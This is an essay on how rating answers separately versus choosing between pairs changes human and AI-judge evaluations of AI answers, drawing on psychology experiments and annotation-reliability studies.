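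Hsee calls a quality hard to evaluate if people cannot tell how good a given value is without a comparison. For example, few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. Hard-to-evaluate qualities have little influence when people see one option, and more when they see two.

He tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One had better sound but held only 5 discs, and the other held 20. He gave each player's distortion rating and told the students that lower was better. He also told some of them the best and worst ratings on the market. The table shows the average price the students would pay.

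| Told the best and worst distortion ratings? | Players seen | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Without the extra information, students preferred the player with better sound only when they saw both players, but with it they preferred that player whether they saw both or just one. Hsee removed the reversal by making one quality easier to judge, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

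A 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White is closer to the two formats used for AI answers. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues review it in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999). Participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. When they compared two settlements directly, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Hsee and colleagues argue that people can recognize unequal treatment without a comparison, but need one to judge whether $500 is a good settlement.

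In the acetaminophen example, a rater without medical training can easily see whether an answer refuses, sounds polite or includes a warning. It is harder to tell from one answer whether the list of people who should take less is complete, whether a toxic amount is accurate, or whether the details would help someone take an overdose. Evaluability predicts that these harder-to-judge qualities will count for more when the rater sees two answers. The comparison could help the full answer by showing what the bounded one leaves out, or hurt it by showing how much dangerous detail the full one adds.

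A visible flaw may also matter more when an answer appears alone. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a larger set that included the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. In the same way, one garbled sentence might lead raters to score a more useful answer below a shorter, cleaner one when they rate each separately, while raters who compare the two side by side would see how much more the longer answer contains.

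Hsee and colleagues cite studies in which students rated slick lecturers with little content higher than duller ones who covered the material in depth. One researcher suggested that students can judge a lecturer's style on its own but need a comparison to judge coverage. Without a comparison, raters may also find it hard to notice when a fluent AI answer leaves out something important.

Hsee and colleagues think that comparing options usually, but not always, leads to better decisions. A shopper may choose ugly loudspeakers because they sound slightly better in the store, then never notice the difference in sound at home. Chatbot users also usually read one answer at a time, so separate ratings may better predict their satisfaction. This argument does not extend to safety, because a dosing error in an answer can hurt a user who never notices it.

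### Judging a case against others of its kind

People also judge a single case by comparing it with others that come to mind. They call an eagle large and a cabin small because they think of other birds and other buildings. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people decide on punishments the same way. They asked 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Texas to judge lawsuits against companies. Some cases involved physical injury, such as a child hurt because a safety cap failed, and others involved financial loss, such as repainted cars sold as new.

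Each participant first judged either an injury case or a financial case alone. They then read a case of the other type, said whether it deserved more or less punishment than the first, and judged it too. The median award for the injury cases was $1 million when people saw them first and $2.25 million when people saw them after a financial case. Awards for the financial cases did not change significantly. Participants who used a rating scale instead of dollars showed the same pattern.

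Sunstein and colleagues conclude that people judge an injury seen alone against other injuries, so they give little weight to the fact that injuries are generally worse than financial losses until they see the two together. Their design may exaggerate the effect of simply showing two cases, because participants had to compare them explicitly before setting the second award.

If raters judge AI answers this way, their standards could vary between prompts, like those of the rater who gives medical questions more leeway. They might give a cruel insult a 0 because it is extreme for an insult, and a slightly wrong dose a 1 because it is a modest medical error, even though the dose could do more harm.

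Sunstein and colleagues' account implies that people should rank two answers the same way in both formats when the answers risk the same kind of harm. However, two answers to one prompt can have different kinds of fault. The refusal about acetaminophen withholds help, while the full answer could help someone take an overdose. If raters consider physical danger the worse fault, it should count for more when they compare the answers side by side than when they give each an overall rating on its own.

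### How earlier answers shift a rating

Raters who score many answers in a row can also compare each one with those they have already seen. Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, describes how this affects ratings. People tend to divide the range of items they have seen into equal steps, and also to use each point on the scale equally often. Their ratings are a compromise between the two. Rufus Pollock's *Theories of Contextual Judgement* gives the formula as

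J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 to 1. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest values seen. F is its position by rank, or (rank − 1) / (N − 1), where N is the number of items and the lowest has rank 1. In experiments, the weight w is about 0.5.

Suppose the bounded answer has a safety of 7 on an underlying scale from 0 to 10. The table shows its predicted rating in two sets of answers, with J multiplied by 3 to fit the four-point safety scale.

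| Safety of the answers seen | R | F | J | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3, 7, 10 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 2.2 |
| 0, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 1.4 |

If we round to the nearest point, the same answer is borderline safe in the first set and borderline unsafe in the second, only because the other answers in the second set are safer. If raters gradually become stricter as developers make their models safer, the share of answers rated unsafe could stay the same even though the answers have improved.

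The theory predicts that two answers will keep their order within one set, because the safer answer has both a higher R and a higher F. This fits Mellers and colleagues' finding that the other gambles people saw changed the numbers they gave but hardly affected the order of the gambles, while the type of response did affect the order. The order could still reverse if raters judged two models' answers in different sets.

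Researchers have found such context effects with lifted weights, the sweetness of lemonade and the pleasantness of facial expressions. More recently, two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the finding that people change which colors they call blue when blue items become more or less common. Range-frequency theory could predict the size of the change.

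### Where the predictions conflict

Prominence and evaluability can have opposite effects. Prominence depends on which quality a rater considers more important, and evaluability depends on which is harder to judge alone. The next table shows which acetaminophen answer should gain when a rater switches from rating answers separately to choosing the better one overall. It assumes that the full answer is more complete and more dangerous than the bounded one.

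| What is hard to judge alone | Rater puts safety first | Rater puts helpfulness first |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Prominence favors bounded; evaluability favors full | Both favor full |
| Danger | Both favor bounded | Prominence favors full; evaluability favors bounded |

The top left cell could apply to many prompts that ask for obviously dangerous information. In that cell, the rater cares most about safety and can recognize the danger without comparing answers, but has to compare them to notice that one is incomplete. Neither theory specifies which effect would be larger.

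Hsee argues that prominence alone cannot explain his results. With the CD players, he removed the reversal by providing information that should not have changed which quality mattered more. This shows that evaluability can cause a reversal. It does not rule out a prominence effect in pairwise choices between AI answers, because going from rating single answers to choosing between two also changes the kind of response people give.

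Both theories are about how people trade one quality against another, so they apply most directly when raters judge answers overall. When raters judge only harm, they have less to trade off. Format could still matter, because harm has several parts. A rater might recognize a severe danger in a single answer but need a comparison to see how likely the answer is to cause it.

### Would trained raters show the same effects?

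Most participants in Hsee's experiments were students who read short descriptions with the important qualities already listed. Someone judging an AI answer has to find those qualities in the text, which could make subtle ones even harder to judge when the answer is seen alone. But raters often have written guidelines and experience with many similar answers. A pharmacist, for example, would probably recognize a wrong dose without seeing a second answer.

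Hsee and colleagues tested how reference points affect ratings by asking 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an unfamiliar test. With no information about typical scores, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a test score of 1,100 to 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the ratings ranged from 3.0 to 8.3. Examples of the safest and least safe answers might help AI raters in the same way.

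Other students knew only that the average test score was 1,250. They gave similar ratings to the two scores below the average (4.6 for 1,100 and 4.7 for 1,200) and to the two above it (6.4 for 1,300 and 6.8 for 1,400), with a clear gap between the pairs. If people rating AI answers know only where the safety threshold is, they may likewise separate safe from unsafe answers but miss differences within each group.

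Familiarity does not always remove the effects. Business students who judged job offers presumably knew something about salaries, but they still showed reversals similar to those in the neighbor experiment. The reversal Nowlis and Simonson found between choices and ratings also remained after they told people the range of microwave prices. Better reference points may therefore reduce the effect of seeing one answer at a time without removing the effect of giving a number instead of a choice.

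In the clearest tests of separate evaluation, each person saw only one option. Hsee and colleagues note that people who judge several options in turn may remember the earlier ones and compare them. Someone who rates hundreds of AI answers also judges them in turn, so evaluability may affect their ratings less than it affected those of Hsee's students, and range-frequency effects may affect them more.

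Judgments may also change when raters see more than two answers at once. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the reversal between joint and separate judgments. A rater who sees the refusal, the bounded answer and the full answer together may therefore rank them differently than pairwise choices would suggest.

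## The same AI answers judged in both formats

Researchers can test how format affects judgments of AI answers by having the same people judge the same answers both ways. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, did this with 720 items from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies, judged by two of 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators rated single replies for quality from 1 to 5. At a different time, they saw both replies, picked the better one or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much better.

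### One person, two formats

The two formats produced about equally consistent data, although developers often collect comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the preferences. Ratings have an advantage on this measure because annotators get credit for agreeing that the replies in one conversation are worse than those in another. When the researchers turned each annotator's two ratings into a preference for the higher-rated reply, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices.

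An annotator's verdicts in the two formats also agreed about as often as different annotators' verdicts in the same format did. The table shows how often two verdicts on the same pair of replies were identical, how often only one was a tie, and how often they favored opposite replies.

| Verdicts compared | Same | Tie in one only | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, choosing and rating | 60% | 28% | 12% |
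| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% |

In the full data, after correcting for chance, annotators agreed with themselves across the two formats (kappa 0.50) more than two annotators agreed with each other in either format, so changing the annotator altered the verdict at least as much as changing the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that the formats may measure different things, partly because agreement across formats is weaker than agreement between annotators. But this is true only after they discard the items on which annotators disagreed most, which raises agreement between annotators almost by definition, to 0.61 for ratings and 0.64 for choices. Agreement across formats rises only to 0.56.

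Some of the 40% of verdicts that changed would probably have changed even if the format had stayed the same. Nobody in the study repeated a task in the same format, so the size of that share is unknown.

Format did affect which items people disagreed about. Dsouza and Kovatchev called a judgment ambiguous if the two annotators were at least three points apart, as they were for about 10% of ratings and 13% of preferences. The two sets of ambiguous items had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Unrelated sets of this size would overlap by a little over 0.1, so some items were hard in both formats, but most caused strong disagreement in only one. A developer who drops disputed items from a dataset would therefore keep different items depending on the format. But with only two annotators per item, one careless judgment can make an item look ambiguous, which would lower the overlap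 even if format had no effect.

The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. In one item, a user keeps asking how to steal a car, and both replies decline to help. One suggests an app like Uber or Lyft, and the other says everyone would be better off if people followed the law. An annotator who took quality to mean usefulness might prefer the first, and one who cared more about discouraging crime might prefer the second. The same annotator could also lean toward one meaning when rating replies and the other when choosing between them.

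Dsouza and Kovatchev report results only for all 720 items together, so their paper does not show whether format matters more for the harmless items than for the helpful ones. Someone could check this using the annotations they have released.

### Clinicians who chose one answer and scored both

A much larger medical study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026), analyzed 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate AI answers to medical questions. More than 700 clinicians picked the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures. The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, based on three kinds of evidence.

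The most direct evidence comes from comparing each clinician's choices with the same clinician's scores. In 5,162 comparisons, the chosen answer had a higher harmlessness score than the rejected one 54% of the time, the same score 42% of the time, and a lower score 4% of the time. When the scores differed, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as more harmless 93% of the time. When accuracy scores differed, they chose the answer they had scored as more accurate 97% of the time.

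Elhassan and colleagues correctly describe the 46% as votes that carry no positive safety signal, but these votes are ties and don't show a conflict between preference and safety. If two answers about acetaminophen are equally harmless, a clinician has to choose on other grounds, such as clarity, and gives up no safety by doing so. The conflicts are the 4%, or about 200 comparisons, in which a clinician preferred the answer he or she considered more harmful. That rate does not distinguish a slightly riskier answer from a dangerous one.

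The second kind of evidence concerns what predicts a clinician's choice. Elhassan and colleagues fitted separate statistical models to three groups of features and compared them using McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(guessing)

L is the probability of the clinicians' actual choices under the model or under guessing. R² is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss, and it approaches 1 as the predictions become confident and correct. The table's last column converts R² into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the answer the clinician chose.

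| Features | Pseudo-R² | Probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or escalating the case | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Harmlessness and accuracy scores | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper calls length, clarity and completeness surface features and concludes that they outweigh safety. The difference is small, and the label is questionable. Clarity and completeness are the clinicians' own ratings, and in medicine completeness often affects safety. An answer about acetaminophen that doesn't say who should take less is incomplete and could hurt someone.

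The two groups of features also overlap heavily. Their pseudo-R² values add up to 1.14, but all the features together reach only 0.731, so the groups share much of their predictive power. A clinician who likes an answer may score it well on everything, or may score it to match a choice already made. The fit of the models cannot show which quality drove the choice, and Elhassan and colleagues present the values as descriptive. The study also provides little evidence about caution, because refusals made up at most about 5% of answers in any reported group, and most comparisons were between two substantive answers.

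The third kind of evidence is the ranking of models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had the highest Bradley-Terry score, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures. The runner-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, would lose to it only 52% of the time according to their scores, and had a failure rate of 7.2%. Across the twelve models in the paper's table, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failure rate is about −0.06, so there is practically no relationship. (The paper gives −0.61, which may be a misplaced decimal point.)

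However, the models did not answer the same questions. Clinicians tended to give image-based cases to models that could process images, and those cases included heart traces (ECGs), where about 90% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. A Bradley-Terry score depends on how a model does against its opponents on the same question, while a failure rate also depends on how hard the model's questions were. Scores and failure rates could therefore be unrelated across models even if clinicians always picked the safer answer. For this reason, Elhassan and colleagues warn against reading their table as a safety ranking.

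The study cannot isolate the effect of format either. Clinicians chose the better answer overall but scored harmlessness separately, so the criterion changed along with the format. Each clinician scored both answers in a pair and may have seen both while scoring, as the reviewers in OpenAI's evaluation did. If clinicians had seen each answer alone, their scores might have conflicted with their choices more than 4% of the time.

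The paper's warning still holds in a narrower sense. Comparisons cannot set a safety threshold, so even if raters had always chosen the safer answer, the preference ranking could not have shown that 5% to 18% of each model's harmlessness ratings were failures.

### How ties inflate disagreement

Ties also account for most of the disagreement in an earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which reported that ratings and choices disagree about 60% of the time. Crowdworkers judged 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose between two answers or called them equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own opinion. For each pair, the researchers combined three people's ratings into one verdict and three people's choices into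 another.

The formats counted as consistent only if their verdicts were identical, which was true of 40.6% of pairs. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, close to the 12% in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

People who used the same format disagreed nearly as much. Bansal and colleagues compared one crowdworker's choice with the combined choice of three others, giving half credit when only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the choices by the same rule gives 63.1%. The comparison is not exact, because verdicts that combine three people should be steadier than one person's choice. Format may therefore still have had some effect, but any such effect was much smaller than 60%.

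In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues describe a third format, in which the rater sees both answers and scores each from 1 to 7. This format differs from the separate ratings only in showing the answers together, which is the difference that evaluability concerns. The two sets of ratings implied different preferences for 58% of 500 pairs.

The researchers suggest that raters attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. They may be right, but they do not report how many of the differences were ties, or how often two sets of separate ratings would differ. Without those figures, the 58% could reflect a large effect of seeing both answers or mostly ordinary inconsistency in the ratings.

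One of their examples shows how such an effect might arise. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and neither answer complied. People who rated each answer on its own judged it against the instructions. They gave the first a score of about 4 and the second about 2, and they listed the rules that the second had broken. Two of the three people who saw both answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison".

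Format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers to each new prompt. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people chose between answers, those selected by the choice-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those selected by the rating-trained model won 39.2%. When people rated answers, the rating-trained model was ahead by 0.7 points. That lead is too small to mean much, but an evaluator who used only ratings would have missed the choice-trained model's 5.9-point lead in the choices.

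### Ratings given with both answers in view

Ratings and choices match much better when the same people give both while looking at the two answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset collected this way. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities, and then recorded which they preferred and how strongly. The difference between the helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90. The comparable figure in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study was 0.55.

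Having both answers in view probably explains part of this gap. The annotators had also just rated the answers when they chose between them, and may have wanted to be consistent. Averaging also contributed to the gap. For each pair, Wang and colleagues took the mean of the three most similar preferences, and they dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. These steps and the removal of outliers raised the weighted kappa of the preferences from 0.489, close to the 0.43 among the students, to 0.843. Dsouza and Kovatchev instead calculated their correlation from raw individual judgments.

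Even in this dataset, the choices showed preferences that the ratings did not. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% had an overall preference for one answer. Annotators could not call two valid answers equally good, so some had to choose between answers they considered equal, but random choices would often have canceled out in the average. A five-point scale may be too coarse to record small differences in helpfulness, or the annotators may have based their choices on other qualities.

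The extra detail made little difference to how well reward models performed. The best one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100 on the benchmark RewardBench, and the best one trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. Wang and colleagues excluded unsafe content from the dataset, so their results cover helpfulness but not its tradeoff with harmlessness.

The next table compares the designs of the four studies.

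| Study | Same people in both formats? | Answers rated alone? | Same criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Yes | Yes | Yes, but undefined |
| Elhassan and colleagues | Yes | Unclear | No: harmlessness scores, overall choice |
| Bansal and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, a mix of qualities |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly: helpfulness ratings, overall choice |

None of them cleanly tested how the format affects judgments of harm. Such a test would have the same people choose the less harmful of two answers and also score the harm of each answer on its own.

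### Differences that are easier to see side by side

A format can also make the difference between two models look larger without changing which one comes out ahead. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, using chatbots from Facebook's AI research group. Some crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked one of their replies at every turn. Others read two finished conversations and picked the better speaker. A third group chatted with a single model, marked each of its replies, and rated it from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers asked which model people preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting.

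They compared the model they expected to be the best with three others that each differed from it in one respect. The table gives the range of the expected best model's win rates across the three questions.

| How the other model differed | Choice at every turn | Choice between conversations | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 74–84% | 73–85% | 58–65% |
| Far fewer parameters | 49–55% | 55–61% | 60–66% |
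| No training on dialogue | 85–93% | 54–70% | 70–73% |

Which format was more sensitive depended on the models being compared. Choices at every turn were best at showing the weakness of the model with no dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that people easily notice such replies when they are in the middle of a conversation and can see a better one. Ratings at the end of the conversation were slightly better than either kind of choice at distinguishing the large model from the small one.

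Comparisons had their clearest advantage in the first row, where the models differed only in the length of their replies. Smith and colleagues think people tend to like longer replies and notice the difference more when they see both replies. This fits the idea that easily compared features count for more when people choose between options.

To convert the ratings into win rates for the table, the researchers repeatedly sampled ratings of the two models and counted how often the first model's were higher. Noise in the ratings pushes this win rate toward 50%, which could make ratings look less sensitive than they are. But in most of the other comparisons, the ratings gave win rates at least as high as the choices between conversations did, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the gap on length.

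Length does not always have this effect. In Bansal and colleagues' study, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length either. But those answers were short and differed in many other ways. If people who compare answers do favor longer ones, the full answer about acetaminophen could do better against the bounded one simply because it is longer.

### What happens when researchers plant a distraction

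A more direct test of this mechanism is to change an irrelevant feature of an answer and see which format's verdicts change. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) did this using four open AI models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, as judges. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge favored. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its factual content or correct its mistakes, and asked the judge again. Pairwise verdicts flipped about 35% of the time and absolute ones about 9%.

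Tripathi and colleagues conclude that comparisons amplify superficial differences. Another possibility is that absolute scores are too coarse to register small differences, since a judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely change its verdict. On pairs built to be equally good, where a tie was the right verdict, the judges gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. In other cases, identical scores can hide a real preference. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges that listen to speech, reports that one judge gave the same score to about 85% of recordings with and without added silence, yet preferred the padded version in only 7% of direct comparisons.

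Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer followed every formatting instruction and the other broke one to three. When they made the faulty answer more assertive, the two larger judges became much worse at picking the correct one in comparisons, especially if the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions. Their absolute scores still ranked the correct answer higher about as often as before. Bluntness therefore cannot explain everything the researchers found, because the scores were sensitive to a real fault and resistant to tone, at least when the fault was a broken formatting instruction.

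Which format is more accurate seems to depend on whether the answers are designed to mislead. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges were more easily swayed by length and an authoritative tone when they compared answers. On a benchmark of deceptively appealing wrong answers, GPT-3.5 was right 52% of the time when it scored answers separately and no more than 36% when it compared them in the ordinary way. The stronger GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 88% to about 86%. On a standard benchmark in the same study, comparison was more accurate, with four judges right 61–69% of the time when they compared answers and 52–62% when they scored them separately.

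These results may not carry over to people. An AI judge can score each answer with no memory of the others, but a person rating a long series cannot. People are also more willing to call a tie than Tripathi and colleagues' judges were. The crowdworkers in Bansal and colleagues' study called a tie for 31% of pairs, even though the interface told them to do so sparingly. A rater who can call a tie is under less pressure to choose based on tone.

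Rating answers separately may not stop a confident tone from biasing people's judgments either. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that assertiveness made human annotators prefer an answer and also distorted their judgments of its errors. If assertive answers look more accurate even to people checking them for mistakes, switching from choices to ratings would reduce the bias less in people than it did in the AI judges.

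The AI experiments also provide little evidence about harm. The judges assessed formatting or general quality, and none of the planted features was a warning or a refusal. A closer test would start with two answers that experts consider equally safe and add a reassuring but empty disclaimer to one. Some people would then choose the safer answer, while others would rate the safety of each answer on its own.

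## How far raters agree with each other and with themselves

To interpret a difference between two formats, we need to know how much people's judgments vary within a single format. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators agreed with each other about as much in one format as in the other, but none repeated a task in the same format. Other researchers have looked at how often people contradict themselves and how much experts disagree about the same answer.

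### Three measures of agreement

The share of items on which two raters match is a misleading measure, because some matches happen by chance. Two people who each call 90% of answers safe would match on 82% of them even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If the two people above matched on 90% of answers, their kappa would be only 0.44.

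Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of raters, and researchers can give large differences more weight than small ones. They usually want alpha to be at least 0.67 or 0.70.

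The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides up the variance in numerical ratings:

ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(residual))

V(answers) is the variance that comes from real differences between answers, and V(raters) is the variance that comes from some raters being stricter than others. V(residual) covers everything else, including disagreements about particular answers. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.27 means that 27% of the variance in ratings reflects differences between answers. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

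All three measures depend on the answers as well as the raters. If the answers are nearly equal in quality, even small differences of opinion will produce a low score.

### Why kappas from different formats are hard to compare

Suppose two raters score the same 100 answers from 1 to 5, and each gives every score 20 times. They agree on 52 answers and differ by one point on the other 48, with 12 of these disagreements between each pair of neighboring scores. The table shows three ways to calculate kappa from these ratings.

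| How the ratings are compared | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only exact matches count | 52% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Near misses get partial credit (quadratic weights) | 97% | 75% | 0.88 |
| Scores of 4 and 5 count as safe, the rest as unsafe | 88% | 52% | 0.75 |

The raters' judgments are the same in every row, so equally consistent raters can have a kappa of 0.75 with a two-way label and 0.40 with a 5-point scale.

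In pairwise judgments, kappa also depends on which answers the researchers paired. If raters choose each side half the time and agree on 95% of pairs with a clearly better answer, their kappa on those pairs is 0.90. The same raters might agree on only 65% of close pairs, which would give a kappa of 0.30.

In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions fitted images. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.65, while their pairwise choices had a kappa of 0.85. Minni and colleagues conclude that people agree more when they compare than when they rate, but the two statistics measure different things. The choices were also easy, because in at least eight of the ten pairs, earlier raters had scored the captions 1.9 or more points apart on a 5-point scale.

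High agreement does not prove that raters measured the right thing. Raters who scored safety by counting warnings would agree almost perfectly, even if the warnings were useless. A single rater's consistency does not prove it either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable, even if the researchers meant something else.

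### When one person rates nearly the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often people contradicted themselves on a 100-point scale in two public datasets. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers took pairs of near-identical items that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms.

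Both figures include rating differences that may have been reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 had the same answer, so annotators were often scoring two different answers. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat.

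The other three PluriHarms pairs asked for the same thing in different words, so they are a fairer test. People's two scores were more than 15 points apart 29.2% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to a reworded version. These people were judging requests, and they might be more or less consistent when judging whether a refusal or a bounded answer is safe.

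In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, answer and model, and 26 of these were greetings, thanks or factual questions. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that people had no real opinion about such exchanges, but carelessness would produce the same pattern. They report that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who passed attention checks, but give no figures.

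Their PluriHarms results provide better evidence. Only 5% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the two reactor prompts. Scores picked at random would differ by that much about half the time, so no more than about 10% of annotators were answering at random. Random answers would then explain about 5 of the 24 percentage points. The average harm score also fell from 80 to 65 between the two reactor prompts, which suggests that many people reacted to the wording in the same way. Annotators may still have read the technical prompts less carefully than the simple ones.

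The study also links inconsistency to leniency, using a different measure. For each annotator, the researchers compared how much scores varied within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's scores. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on average. The measure itself may create some of this link, because it counts a person who gives every prompt about child harm 100 as perfectly consistent, and a person who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones as less so.

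In a simulation with panels of five annotators per prompt, removing the less consistent half of annotators flipped the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 flipped prompts for this filter and 11 for the opposite one, which kept only the less consistent half. The 18.6% may therefore combine the two, in which case the first filter alone flipped about 11% of labels. The study does not show whether the new labels were better than the old ones.

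Screening out unreliable raters in advance would be difficult, because age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained almost none of the differences in how consistent raters were.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Expertise does not guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health prompts, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Every point on every scale had a written description, and the raters practiced together for 90 minutes beforehand. The table gives the ICC for five of the qualities.

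| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The table includes the lowest and highest of the eight agreement scores, and even the highest was poor. Averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would improve reliability, but slowly. By the standard formula, it would take 16 psychiatrists to raise the reliability of the average rating for likelihood of harm to 0.75, which counts as excellent, and 32 to do the same for boundaries.

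Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On the 5-point scales, their ratings differed by an average of 0.60 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. Disagreement was marginally higher still for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, though that average also rounds to 0.60. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small.

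The widest gap between two raters was on boundaries, meaning how clear the chatbot was about its limits. Rater A's average was 3.82 and Rater C's was 2.13, a difference of 1.69 points. C gave 92% of the answers a 2. In an interview, C said that to get a high score, the chatbot had to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional. It was enough for A that the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

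The psychiatrists' alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as structured disagreement, worse than chance. But a difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If one rater always gave a 4 and another always gave a 2, their ratings of the same answer would always differ, while two ratings drawn at random from the dataset would differ only half the time. The interviews are stronger evidence that the psychiatrists held different views of good care.

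The harm ratings are harder to interpret. C's averages for severity and likelihood were 4.7 and 4.8, close to the maximum of 5, so C gave most answers similar scores, which would lower the ICC. According to the paper's methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in its results section, a high harm score means more harm, so it is unclear whether C found the answers safer or more dangerous than the other psychiatrists did.

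### Which disagreements a pairwise format removes

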